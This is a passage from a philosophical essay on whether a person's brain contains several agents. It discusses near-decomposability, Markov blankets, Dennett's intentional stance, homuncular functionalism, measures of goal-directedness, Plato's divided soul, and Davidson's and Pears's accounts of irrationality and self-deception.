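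Even wide-scope encapsulation is hard to establish, because a system that uses little information may still have access to the rest. Someone who reads only five books in a library one afternoon may have been free to read any of the others. Richard Samuels makes a similar point against Carruthers, who argued that thinking would take too long if its parts had unlimited access to information. A system with unlimited access could avoid the problem by not looking everything up.

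### Closure by degrees

If closure is a matter of degree, one could try to measure it using an idea from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. In one of his examples, thick walls separate the rooms of a building, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room soon even out, while the rooms take far longer to match each other. In the short run, each room's temperatures change almost independently of the other rooms. In the long run, the rooms do affect each other, but roughly only through their average temperatures.

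Fodor thought that scientists make progress when they can isolate a simple part of a system and find that it behaves much the same alone as it does within the system, and he wanted a science of the mind to do something similar. Experimenters who damage one area of a rat's brain and then test the rat rely on a similar assumption. If the damage changed how every other area worked, they could learn little about what the damaged area did.

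Take four units, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each linked to the other three. They might be four small groups of neurons, and the strength of a link might be how much activity in one group changes activity in the other. Let *a*–*b* and *c*–*d* have strength 0.9 and the other four links strength 0.1. There are three ways to divide the units into two pairs, and each cuts four links:

{a, b} | {c, d}: 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4

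{a, c} | {b, d}: 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0

{a, d} | {b, c}: 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0

The first division cuts a fifth as much link strength as either of the others, so it is clearly the natural one. If every link instead had a strength of 0.5, all three divisions would cut a total of 2.0, and none would be better.

Most real cases will lie between these. If the two favoured links have strength *x* and the other four have strength *y*, the best division cuts links with a total strength of 4*y*, and each of the others cuts 2*x* + 2*y*, a difference of 2(*x* − *y*). With strengths of 0.51 and 0.49, the totals are 1.96 and 2.00. The first division still has the lower total, but a small error in measuring the links could change the result.

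The example also compares only divisions into pairs. When every link is 0.5, splitting off a single unit cuts only 1.5, less than any division into pairs, and leaving all four together cuts nothing. A rule that only minimised the total cut would therefore never divide a brain. Anyone who wants to divide it has to decide how much cutting is acceptable and whether to favour parts of similar size. Methods for finding communities in brain networks build in such choices.

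Even a perfect division of a system into parts would not establish what kind of system it is. The same numbers could describe four cubicles in Simon's building, if link strength represented how fast heat passes through a partition.

### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a more exact notion of a boundary, the Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that separates some variables from all the rest, so anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a version of Pearl's example. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have promised to phone if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes calls when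 there is no alarm.

To work out how likely John is to call, it is enough to know whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is. Once those are known, news of the burglar or of Gloria makes no difference. So the alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of John's call. Formally, the inside and the outside are independent given the blanket:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

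In a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that depend directly on it, a variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The blanket of the movement in the house is the burglar and the cat (its parents), the alarm (its child) and the power surge (the alarm's other parent). The surge is included because, once the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

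The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have used Markov blankets to define the boundaries of living things and minds. This is part of his free energy principle, which says that any system that keeps itself going can be treated as minimising free energy, roughly a measure of how badly its model of the world fits what it senses. A blanket consists of sensory states, which the outside affects, and active states, through which the inside usually affects the world. The states inside the blanket are supposed to belong to the agent, and those outside to its environment. If blankets did mark the boundaries of agents, one could count a brain's subagents by looking for blankets inside it.

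Bruineberg and colleagues examine the simulation that did most to popularize the idea. Friston modelled particles moving through a fluid and interacting through Newtonian and electrochemical forces until they formed a rough blob. He then picked out the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states and traced their Markov blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones much as a membrane surrounds a cell. But Friston had chosen the internal states before he looked for their blanket, and a different cut-off would have given more or fewer than eight. He also counted only electrochemical influences as connections, although the particles exerted Newtonian forces on each other too.

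A Markov blanket can be found for any choice of variables. In the alarm example, if the inside is the cat and Gloria's telephone call, the blanket is the movement, the burglar and the alarm. Given those three, the cat and the call are independent of the power surge, John's call and his tinnitus, but nobody would call the cat and the call together an agent. There are 254 ways to choose some but not all of the example's eight variables, and every choice has a blanket, though some choices leave nothing outside it. Any handful of variables in a model of the brain also has a blanket.

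Choosing a sensible starting point doesn't remove the difficulty. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the tap and a command from the patient's brain are two possible causes of activity in the same spinal neurons. If the command is the inside, those neurons are its child and the hammer is their other parent, so the hammer belongs to the patient's Markov blanket. Adding the stretched tendon to the model, between the hammer and the neurons, puts the tendon in the blanket instead, but only because the model is more detailed. Adding more steps could move the boundary all the way to the nearest synapse.

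Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish Pearl blankets, which are features of a model, from Friston blankets, which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist. Counting only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy does not help much either. One can describe a Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, as minimising free energy, but it is no more an agent than a thermostat is.

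### The replies

The journal printed 35 replies, and several defended the use of blankets to mark off agents. In *What realism about agents requires*, Mark Sprevak thinks it is a mistake to expect a single correct boundary. He points out that people count cells, brain regions, human beings and nations as agents for different purposes, and that the boundaries of these agents cut across each other. Researchers have to say what sort of agent they mean before they look for its boundary, and the assumptions that seem arbitrary to Bruineberg and colleagues are a way of doing that. Javier Sánchez-Cañizares adds that physicists also have to assume a division between a system and its environment before they can calculate anything.

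These replies weaken the charge that blankets are merely convenient fictions, but they don't make blankets any more useful for finding subagents. If Sprevak is right, a neuroscientist must already know what kind of agent she is looking for in the dieter's brain, which is what she hoped to learn from the blanket.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum to a sharp distinction between Markov blankets as modelling tools and as real boundaries. A scientist can start with a blanket as a tool and add detail about the system, such as the processes by which a living thing produces itself, until the model amounts to specific claims about real mechanisms. They say the blanket is still useful in such a model because it specifies the parts that concern boundaries. This is probably the best case for blankets,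 though it gives them a modest role. A less hopeful reply, *There is no "inference within a model"*, argues that neither kind of blanket is suited to settling whether the mind lies wholly inside the head.

Shared history causes another problem, which would be acute inside a brain. Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl show that an agent's internal states are usually not independent of the outside world given only what it is sensing and doing at the moment, because both depend on what happened earlier. If the dieter's planning and craving systems both carry traces of the cake she ate last Sunday, their states would be related even if no signal was passing between them now. Virgo and colleagues suggest conditioning on the whole history of sensing and acting, which would separate the inside from the outside under mild assumptions. But a boundary defined by a system's entire past could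 not be located on a brain scan.

In *Who tailors the blanket?*, Keisuke Suzuki, Katsunori Miyahara and Kengo Miyazono object that organisms make their own boundaries, whereas Friston's account presupposes that a blanket is already there. Barandiaran and colleagues had also required agents to draw their own borders. In *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing*, Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado (2022) place the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", because a thinking creature has to represent the boundary between itself and the world to work out what its actions will do. A subagent of this kind would need some way to tell the signals it had caused from those that came from the rest of the brain. This ability would be much better evidence of agency than a blanket drawn by a scientist, but also much harder to find.

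### Boundaries that last

One can also look for systems that hold together over time. David Krakauer and colleagues (2020), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, propose that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. If S is the state of the system and t is a moment in time, the simplest measure is

I(S_t; S_{t+1})

which is how much knowing the system's state now reduces uncertainty about its state at the next step. A second measure makes the same comparison with the state of the environment already known, and so leaves out whatever one could have predicted from the environment alone. Individuality then comes in degrees. It also requires no membrane or fixed location, so a subagent that moved around the brain like Biehl's glider could still count as an individual.

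A swinging pendulum would score high on the simplest measure of closure, since its present position and speed predict its next state almost perfectly, yet it has no goals. So this kind of closure also fails to distinguish agents from other cohesive systems.

Measures of closure become useful once there is some other reason to think an agent is present. Suppose a neuroscientist found a circuit in the dieter's brain that pursued cake and changed its methods when they stopped working. She would still have to decide whether the memory of who has the key was part of that agent or part of its surroundings. If the memory interacted with the circuit far more than with the rest of the brain, that would be a reason to include it. If she had found this close interaction but no pursuit of cake, she would have no reason yet to call the system an agent.

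## Is a brain system an agent whenever it helps to treat it as one?

The friend who holds the dieter's key can guess that the dieter will phone at about ten without knowing anything about the dieter's neurons. She only has to suppose that the dieter wants the cake, remembers who has the key and will act sensibly to get it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this kind of prediction. If he is right, a neuroscientist can test whether a brain system is an agent by treating it as one and seeing how well she predicts what it does.

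### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting a chess-playing computer's moves. From the physical stance, an opponent would work out the next move from the state of the machine's parts and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but the machine has far too many parts for it to be practical. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

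From the design stance, the opponent relies on what each part of the machine is for and ignores what it is made of. If she knows the program, she can follow its instructions to predict the next move, and her prediction will be correct as long as nothing breaks. People take the same stance when they strike a match and expect it to light.

The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complicated for their designers to predict in this way. A player did better to work out the best move, given the rules, the position and the goal of checkmate, and expect the machine to make it. A player who does this takes the intentional stance, which means she credits the system with beliefs and desires and works out what it would be rational to do given them. Her prediction will be wrong if the machine breaks down or is poorly designed. We predict animals in the same way. We can tell which way a mouse will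 go when it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, without knowing how the mouse was trained.

Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by crediting it with beliefs, and he did not claim that the computer really has them. A thing is therefore an intentional system only in relation to somebody's strategy for predicting it. The computer's opponent can take the intentional stance while its repairman takes the physical one, and neither is mistaken. This seems to make agency a matter of convenience, in which case the dieter's brain would contain as many agents as her friend found it useful to imagine.

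### Patterns that are there to be found

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues that treating a system as an agent is more than a convenience. Dennett printed frames of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternated with ten white ones to form five black bars, then added varying amounts of random noise. Describing a frame dot by dot takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits. Giving the rule and listing the exceptions is usually shorter, but with enough noise the list becomes so long that the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

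Suppose the dieter's friend records whether the dieter rings on each of 100 evenings. Using one bit per evening, the record takes 100 bits. If the dieter rang on 90 evenings, the friend could instead write "she rings" and list the ten exceptions. Each exception takes about seven bits, because seven bits are enough to number 128 evenings, so the total is about 70 bits plus a few for the rule. With 20 exceptions, the list alone would take 140 bits, which is longer than the evening-by-evening record.

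Taking the intentional stance can give better predictions than the rule "she rings". Perhaps the dieter didn't ring on the evenings when her friend was abroad or the cake was finished. An observer who assumes that the dieter wants cake and knows these facts would expect her not to ring on those evenings, and so wouldn't have to list them as exceptions. The observer could also predict what the dieter would do in situations that have never come up, such as her friend changing her number.

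One of Dennett's examples uses the Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns called gliders travel across a grid. In principle, one could build a computer out of gliders and other patterns, on a grid of perhaps ten trillion cells, and have it play chess. An observer who knew only the rule for single cells could predict every cell perfectly, but would have to follow them through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could predict their behaviour by working out White's best move. She would sometimes be wrong, but she would save an enormous amount of work. Dennett thinks people save as much when they expect a man to duck if somebody throws a brick at him.

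Some interpretations fail this test. Astrologers, for example, find intricate patterns in human affairs, but Dennett points out that nobody has ever got rich by betting on them.

The dieter easily passes as one agent if her friend assumes that her desires change with the hour. If she wanted above all to lose weight at ten at night as much as at breakfast, she would not phone for the key. She also passes as two agents, like Schelling's selves that take turns in command. This reading predicts the locked cupboard and the phone call, and it suggests that the morning self might ask the friend to switch off her phone. But one far-sighted agent with changing desires would ask for the same thing. Both descriptions are much shorter than a list of everything the dieter does, so both patterns are real on Dennett's test. One could also ask which description is shorter, but the test only compares each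 of them with the list.

Dennett accepts this kind of result. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman, Ella, differently. Both predict her behavior well, and each attributes his errors to noise. Sometimes they disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Dennett argues that one of them could be right about that without having the better interpretation overall, since the other may be right just as often on other occasions. There might be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs was really Ella's. He was discussing two interpretations of a single agent, but the argument applies at least as well to interpretations that disagree about how many agents there are.

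### Stupider and stupider

Treating the dieter as an agent helps to predict what she will do, but it doesn't explain how she manages to behave like one. The traditional mistake is to explain this by putting another agent inside her, a little person whom philosophers call a homunculus. If she could see only because a homunculus in her head watched a screen, it would need a smaller homunculus in its own head, and so on for ever.

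Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, credits the psychologist Fred Attneave with noticing in 1961 that homunculi are harmless if they are less clever than the person they help to explain. Dennett and the philosopher William Lycan developed this idea into homuncular functionalism. On this view, a psychologist divides an intelligent ability into simpler abilities, assigns each to a part, and then divides each part's ability in the same way. In one of Dennett's examples, an engineer who wants a computer to understand questions in English breaks the problem into recognising questions, telling subjects from predicates and ignoring irrelevant ways of parsing the sentence. She keeps dividing until the remaining tasks are plainly mechanical.

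We could divide the dieter's telephone call in the same way, into remembering who has the key, finding the number and judging whether her friend is awake. Remembering might involve one system that searches for names connected with the key and another that rejects unlikely ones. Several steps further down, the parts are neurons that fire when they receive enough input. There is no infinite regress, because each part does less than the whole it belongs to and the series ends with parts that need no intelligence.

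If this is how minds work, agency probably comes in degrees. The dieter is an agent and a single neuron presumably isn't, but there is no clear point between them at which agency ends. Suppose a psychologist divides the dieter into three systems and each of those into four smaller ones. If only the dieter is clever enough to count, there is one agent. If the three systems count as well, there are four, and if the smaller ones also count, there are 16. These agents are nested inside each other, so they don't divide her brain into separate parts that don't overlap.

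The simple subagents of homuncular functionalism are not what people have in mind when they say that part of them wants cake. The part that wants cake is about as intelligent as the dieter, because it can use everything she knows. It would not help explain how she plans, since it would itself need the ability to plan. So the success of homuncular functionalism would support the existence of many simple subagents, such as one that finds telephone numbers, but not of a subagent as intelligent as the dieter.

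### Can part of a person want anything?

Some philosophers think it makes no sense to attribute a desire to any part of a brain, however simple. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) that psychological words "apply essentially to the whole living animal, not to its parts", as Drayson quotes them. They call applying such a word to a part the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. On their view, a scientist who writes that the striatum expects a reward has misused the word "expects", rather than made a claim that experiments could refute.

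They follow Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that only a living human being, or something that behaves like one, can see or be conscious. Dennett based his reply on the exception for things that behave like a human being. He said it was a surprising discovery that parts of the brain do things very like guessing and deciding, and that the likeness is close enough to justify stretching the words. He did not think the parts guess or decide in the full sense. Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* quotes him as saying they have "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of the abilities.

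Figdor thinks Dennett conceded too much. She sees nothing wrong with giving a part the same ability as the whole, and points out that scientists do this all the time. Planets rotate, and so do the nuclei of their atoms. Nobody says that the nuclei only quasi-rotate, because the same equations apply to both. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. She also objects that Dennett's reply is too easy, because no evidence could count against a defender of homunculi who can dismiss every expectation found in a part as not a real one.

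Figdor argues that psychology now has its own equations to fill the role of the laws of rotation. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff's 1978 drift-diffusion model describes simple choices, such as whether a blurred picture shows a house or a face. Evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the chooser then responds. A lower threshold makes her faster but less accurate. Researchers developed the model on humans and later used it to study decisions in fruit flies, without knowing in advance whether it would fit them. Similarly, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a model of learning by prediction for whole animals in 1981 and suggested that it might also fit groups of neurons. Twenty years later, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used it to simulate the activity of real neurons.

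These examples count strongly against a ban on psychological words for parts, because it would be odd to forbid scientists from using a word before they had checked whether it applies. They are weaker evidence that any part wants something. Anything that moves in the right way rotates, but it is less clear that anything that accumulates input to a threshold decides, since a bucket that fills under an unsteady tap and then tips over does something similar. Figdor grants that when a model fits in a new area, the ordinary words used to interpret it may change meaning. But if she is right, the craving's cleverness is no longer a reason to rule it out. A part could plan as well as the whole does, though someone would still have to explain how either plans.

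Drayson distinguishes Bennett and Hacker's complaint, which is about the meaning of words, from the regress worry, which is about whether an explanation explains anything. A scientist could use words correctly and still offer a useless explanation, or misuse them and still offer a useful one.

Drayson also argues that "personal" and "subpersonal" should name two kinds of explanation, though many philosophers use them to name two kinds of mental state. A personal explanation describes the events that led to an action. For example, the dieter rang because she wanted cake and believed that her friend had the key. A subpersonal explanation describes the parts that make an ability possible and what each of them does, much as the structure of glass can explain how a window shatters. An account of how the dieter remembers the number would be subpersonal, even if it used words like "search" and "reject".

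Neither kind of explanation settles whether the parts have minds. Some philosophers treat talk of subsystems as a guide to where in the brain to look, and expect to discard it once the biology is known. Lycan identifies a person's mental states with the states of her subsystems, but Drayson notes that he presents this as a further claim about what exists, not as a consequence of how psychologists explain things. So a psychologist can correctly write that one system values the cake and another values the diet without having found two things that value anything the way the dieter does.

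### Measuring how much the stance helps

"Useful for prediction" is vague, and computer scientists have tried to make it exact. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea and measure how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

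MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the policy the system actually follows, and U is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is. The sum is over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is whatever can directly influence decision D, such as what the system sees, and |dom(D)| is the number of options for that decision. E_π is an average over the system's actual behaviour.

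The policies π′ are the predictor's models of a system that pursues U. For each achievable level of success, she takes the most random policy that reaches it, so that she assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. The maximum selects whichever of these models predicts best, so a clumsy system can still score above zero. For a single decision, the models give each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β measures competence. Daw and colleagues used the same form for their rats.

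Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, each equally often, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best model has β = log 2 and also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Using natural logarithms:

assuming the goal: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

guessing at random: log 0.5 = −0.69

MEG = −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

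A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose by coin toss would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure only reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

Some features of MEG fit the ordinary idea of a goal. A system scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score for reaching a target fell as they made the target larger. More policies would reach a larger target anyway, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to.

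But the score depends heavily on what the predictor measures. If she treats the action itself as the goal, any system that responds in a fixed way gets the highest possible score, including a knee that jerks whenever a doctor taps it. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals in terms of the effects of actions. They also warn that a low score may only mean that nobody measured the right effect.

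A more serious problem for identifying subagents is that MEG compares a goal's predictions only with chance. A thermostat that always chooses whichever of two options brings the room closer to 20 degrees would score 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. But the rule "heat when it is colder than 20 degrees" predicts the thermostat's behavior just as well without referring to a goal.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make a comparison closer to the one needed. They describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which usually does whatever best serves some goal. If M_d is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible devices, M_g is the same for many possible agents, and the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

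P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle could respond only to its last move and what was in front of it, while treated as an agent, it had one of the balloons as its goal. The numbers below are the negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so the lower number in each row belongs to the better description.

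| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The triangle that went straight to a balloon was over 900 times as likely to take that path under the agent description as under the device description. A rule about turning predicts the wall-follower's path far better than any of the four goals does, even though the wall-follower can seem to want to avoid walls.

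Another run resembles the case of the dieter. The triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course partway for another. Treating it as an agent with a single fixed goal gave a score of 92.14, much worse than the 64.49 for treating it as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score improved to 30.30. An observer who assumed that an agent must have one lasting goal would therefore have mistaken this one for a device. Orseau and colleagues did not test a description in which two agents take turns controlling the triangle, and it is hard to see how its predictions would differ from those of a description in which one agent changes its goal.

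Their comparison is limited if the class of devices includes every possible program, because some of those programs pursue goals. Describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed amount of extra description, so the odds in favour of an agent can't rise beyond a certain point, however much behaviour is observed. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which weakens the effect. Their inventors have tried both this test and MEG only in simple grid worlds, which are very different from a circuit in the striatum.

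### What a subagent has to beat

Without a comparison of this kind, the intentional stance counts far too many things as agents. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) notes that, by Dennett's definition, any object is an intentional system if assuming that it will behave rationally is a useful way to predict it. One could say that a liver wants to keep blood sugar steady, and so stores sugar after meals and releases it overnight, or that the part of a chess program that scores the king's safety wants the king to be safe. Both descriptions predict fairly well, but few people would call either thing an agent.

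The liver and the chess routine don't count as agents, because a design-level description predicts their behavior better than treating them as agents does. Insulin makes the liver hold back sugar, and an injection of it can do so even when the blood already has too little. This is predictable from how the liver responds to insulin, but not from the assumption that the liver wants to keep blood sugar steady. Similarly, the chess routine may award points for a row of pawns in front of the king even when those pawns trap him, which is predictable just from how the routine awards points.

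So a system should count as an agent only if crediting it with beliefs and desires predicts its behavior better than a description of how it is designed to work that is roughly as long and as easy to use. Without that restriction, nothing would qualify, not even the dieter. Dennett accepts that predictions from the design stance are more accurate than those from the intentional stance, and that physical ones are more accurate still. The intentional stance is preferable only because the others usually take so much effort to use.

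On this test, whether a system is an agent depends partly on who is predicting its behavior. An engineer with a modern laptop could easily step through a chess program from 1971 that had baffled its designers. On Dennett's early definition, the program might no longer be an intentional system for her, although nothing in it had changed. His later view handles this case better, because the pattern in the program's moves exists even if she ignores it. Orseau and colleagues accept that agency depends on what the observer knows and how efficiently the observer can use each kind of description.

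A fair comparison would still leave agents at several scales, and Dennett's test was never meant to leave only one. An economist may predict a household best by treating it as one buyer, while the dieter's friend treats the dieter as the agent, and a psychologist might do well by treating a system inside her as one. *Is any pattern nonreal?* (McAllister, 2026) addresses which patterns deserve to be called real. Data contain many patterns, and McAllister has long pressed philosophers to explain how to tell which ones are evidence of something in the world.

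The rat's habit circuit is better described at the design level than as an agent. If the circuit wanted pellets, it should stop prompting the rat to press the lever once pellets make the rat ill, but it doesn't. One could keep the desire by adding a belief that the pellets are still good, but Dennett regards the repeated need for such repairs as a sign that an interpretation is failing. The design-level description, in terms of stored values, explains the behavior without them.

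The controller that searches ahead in Daw and colleagues' model has a better claim to being an agent. Its map of the task and its values for outcomes closely resemble beliefs and desires, so describing its design already comes close to taking the intentional stance. The intentional description is also shorter, since it leaves out the steps of the search. But it predicts nothing that we couldn't predict by saying that the rat wants food and knows how to get it. The same is true of the dieter's craving. No simple rule linking hunger to movement would predict the telephone call. We can predict it by attributing a desire for cake and a knowledge of telephones to the craving, but we can predict it just as easily by attributing them to the dieter.

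Treating a brain system as a subagent therefore has to give better predictions than either treating the whole person as one agent or describing a mechanism. It might do so if the dieter behaved in ways that no single agent with her memories and changing wishes would. For example, if she searched the kitchen for the key at ten at night, not knowing she had given it away that morning, her friend would predict her behavior better by keeping two lists of what she knew.

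## Does inner conflict show that there is more than one agent?

A dieter who searched for a key she had given away would be unusual, because people in inner conflict usually know what they have done. They want two incompatible things at once, or one thing in the morning and another at night. This conflict alone can seem to show that a person contains two agents. The best-known argument of this kind is in Plato's *Republic*, written about 2,400 years ago.

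### Plato's thirsty man

In *The Republic*, Plato describes a thirsty man who is unwilling to drink. Something in the man's soul urges him to drink, and something stronger forbids it. Plato concludes that these are two different things. He says the urge comes from "passion and disease" and the forbidding from reason.

Duncombe, in *The Role of Relatives in Plato's Partition Argument, Republic IV 436b9–439c9*, sets out the argument in detail. In a shortened form, it runs:

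1. A single thing cannot do or undergo opposites simultaneously, provided that both concern the same object and the same aspect of the thing.
2. Desiring something and rejecting it are opposites.
3. Thirst is the desire for drink.
4. Some people are thirsty and reject drink at the same time.
5. So those people are not single things, and their souls have parts.

Plato illustrates the first step with an archer. One hand pushes the bow while the other pulls it, so no single thing does both, even though the archer seems to. The argument works here because pushing and pulling are opposites.

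It is less clear that the argument works for the thirsty man. He wants to drink and also wants not to drink, which is very common, whereas nobody can both want to drink and not want to drink. Two ropes can pull a boat north and south at the same time, and this doesn't show that the boat has a northern part and a southern part. A defender of Plato could reply that "desire" here means setting out to do something, since one person can't set out both to drink and to refuse. But the man who refuses isn't setting out to drink, so the fourth step is false on this reading. The argument needs a kind of desire that is strong enough to exclude its opposite but too weak to produce action, and thirst isn't obviously like that.

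Duncombe discusses two other problems. The first is that the argument may yield no parts. If the man wants a drink but rejects this one because it would harm him, his desire and his rejection have different objects, so they aren't opposites in Plato's sense. The second is that the argument may yield too many parts. Suppose his appetite wants a hot drink and dislikes sweetness, and someone offers him a drink that is hot and sweet. His appetite now both desires and rejects the same drink, so by the same argument it must have two parts of its own. With enough such preferences, he would have indefinitely many parts.

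Some commentators avoid the second problem by saying that Plato meant only a special sort of conflict, such as wanting to eat meat while being disgusted by that desire. Duncombe thinks this is unnecessary because, on his reading, Plato holds that thirst and its opposite both relate only to drink, not to hot drink or good drink. The two then always have the same object, and the argument can't be repeated for each kind of drink. This may well be what Plato meant, but the argument would then apply to few real people. For example, a man who refuses water because his doctor has warned him against it isn't averse to drink as such.

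Even a successful version of the argument would only show that the man has parts. The archer's hands are parts of the archer, but neither is an agent, and the archer uses both to shoot.

### A cause that is not a reason

The philosopher Donald Davidson also thought the mind has parts, but he did not infer them from competing desires. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), he pointed out that there are reasons for and against almost any action. A person who weighs these reasons is being reasonable. Davidson thought that weighing them presupposes that they are in the same part of the mind, because otherwise they couldn't be compared.

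Davidson was interested in people who weigh their reasons and then act against their own conclusion. In his example, adapted from Freud, a man in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, it occurs to him that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. Davidson adds that the man does this even though he thinks, all things considered, that the trip isn't worth the trouble.

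The man has a reason to go back, since he wants to remove a danger, but he has already considered this reason and judged that others outweigh it. He also accepts the principle that one should do what one judges best overall. His desire to move the branch makes him ignore this principle, although the desire is no reason to think the principle wrong. So one of his mental states has caused a change in another without being a reason for that change.

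Davidson noticed that one person's mental state often causes a mental state in someone else without being a reason for it. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, my wish causes you to want to see the flower. But my wish isn't your reason for wanting to see it, and you may know nothing about it. This isn't puzzling, because the cause and the effect are in different minds. Davidson proposed that something similar can happen within one person. He drew a boundary between two parts of the mind wherever a mental state in one part affects the other without giving it a reason. Each part has its own supporting beliefs and desires, and is more consistent than the person as a whole.

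Davidson let these parts overlap, so they are not quite a partition in the usual sense. For example, the man's knowledge of where the park is could belong to both. Davidson also said there was no need to treat the parts as independent agents.

That caution seems right, because the same kind of causation occurs in cases where nobody would look for a second agent. Davidson gives the example of a person who remembers a name by humming a tune. The tune brings the name to mind but is no reason to think it the right one. In a more admirable example of his, someone who dislikes one of her desires tries to get rid of it, for reasons that the desire itself does not supply. If the dieter trained herself to stop wanting cake, that would be a sensible project for a single agent, even though it crosses a boundary of the kind Davidson describes.

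### Must the parts be agents?

John Heil objected that Davidson didn't need the boundary. Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* quotes Heil's case of a man who insults someone called Wayne against his better judgement. According to Heil, the man ranks his desire to insult Wayne quite low, but the desire is stronger than its ranking suggests. He acts irrationally because he acts against his judgement, and one undivided mind can do that.

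Amen replies that Heil has explained why the man insults Wayne but not what makes this irrational. Davidson thought that intending to do something amounts to judging, without qualification, that it is desirable. On Amen's reading, this judgement clashes with the principle that one should act on one's best judgement, and a single mind that held both would openly contradict itself. We could then no longer make sense of what the man thinks. Putting his intention to insult Wayne and the principle in different parts of his mind avoids the contradiction.

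This reply will persuade only those who accept Davidson's account of intention. People can easily believe that they should act on their best judgement and then fail to do so. Amen also describes the division as a metaphor that helps us interpret people, not as a discovery about how the mind works, so this defence does not identify anything a neuroscientist could look for.

David Pears went further than Davidson in *Motivated Irrationality* (1984). He discussed people who believe what they want to believe, such as a man who thinks he is handsome despite having seen plenty of evidence to the contrary. Pears proposed that a subsystem can form around the wish for such a belief. This subsystem would be a subagent in the full sense. It is organised like a person and is rational from its own point of view. It wants the rest of the person to hold the belief, knows that some cautionary thought would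 prevent this, and keeps the thought from having any effect.

Mark Johnston argued against such subsystems in *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind* (1988). He asked why one part of a person would want to deceive another. It might enjoy deception for its own sake, or think it knows best what the other part should believe, but neither motive is very plausible. Johnston thought a simpler process could explain self-deception. Believing that he is handsome makes the man less anxious, and minds may just tend to form beliefs that reduce anxiety, as plants grow towards light. Johnston called such tendencies mental tropisms, which serve a purpose without anything in the man intending to achieve it.

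The two accounts should make different predictions. If a friend kept showing the man unflattering photographs, a subagent of Pears's kind could respond by finding a new way to protect the belief, perhaps by picking a quarrel with the friend. A tropism would keep working in the same way or stop working. To decide between the accounts, we therefore need to know whether the system changes its methods when they fail, not just that the man's mind is in conflict. The same test separates goal-directed control from habit.

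### When the preference itself changes

Plato, Davidson and Pears were all concerned with conflict at a single time. The man in the park gets off the tram while thinking he should stay on it. The dieter's case may be different. If at ten at night she sincerely thinks that cake would be better than keeping to her diet, her judgement has changed since breakfast and she isn't acting against it. The conflict is between what she wanted at breakfast and what she wants at night.

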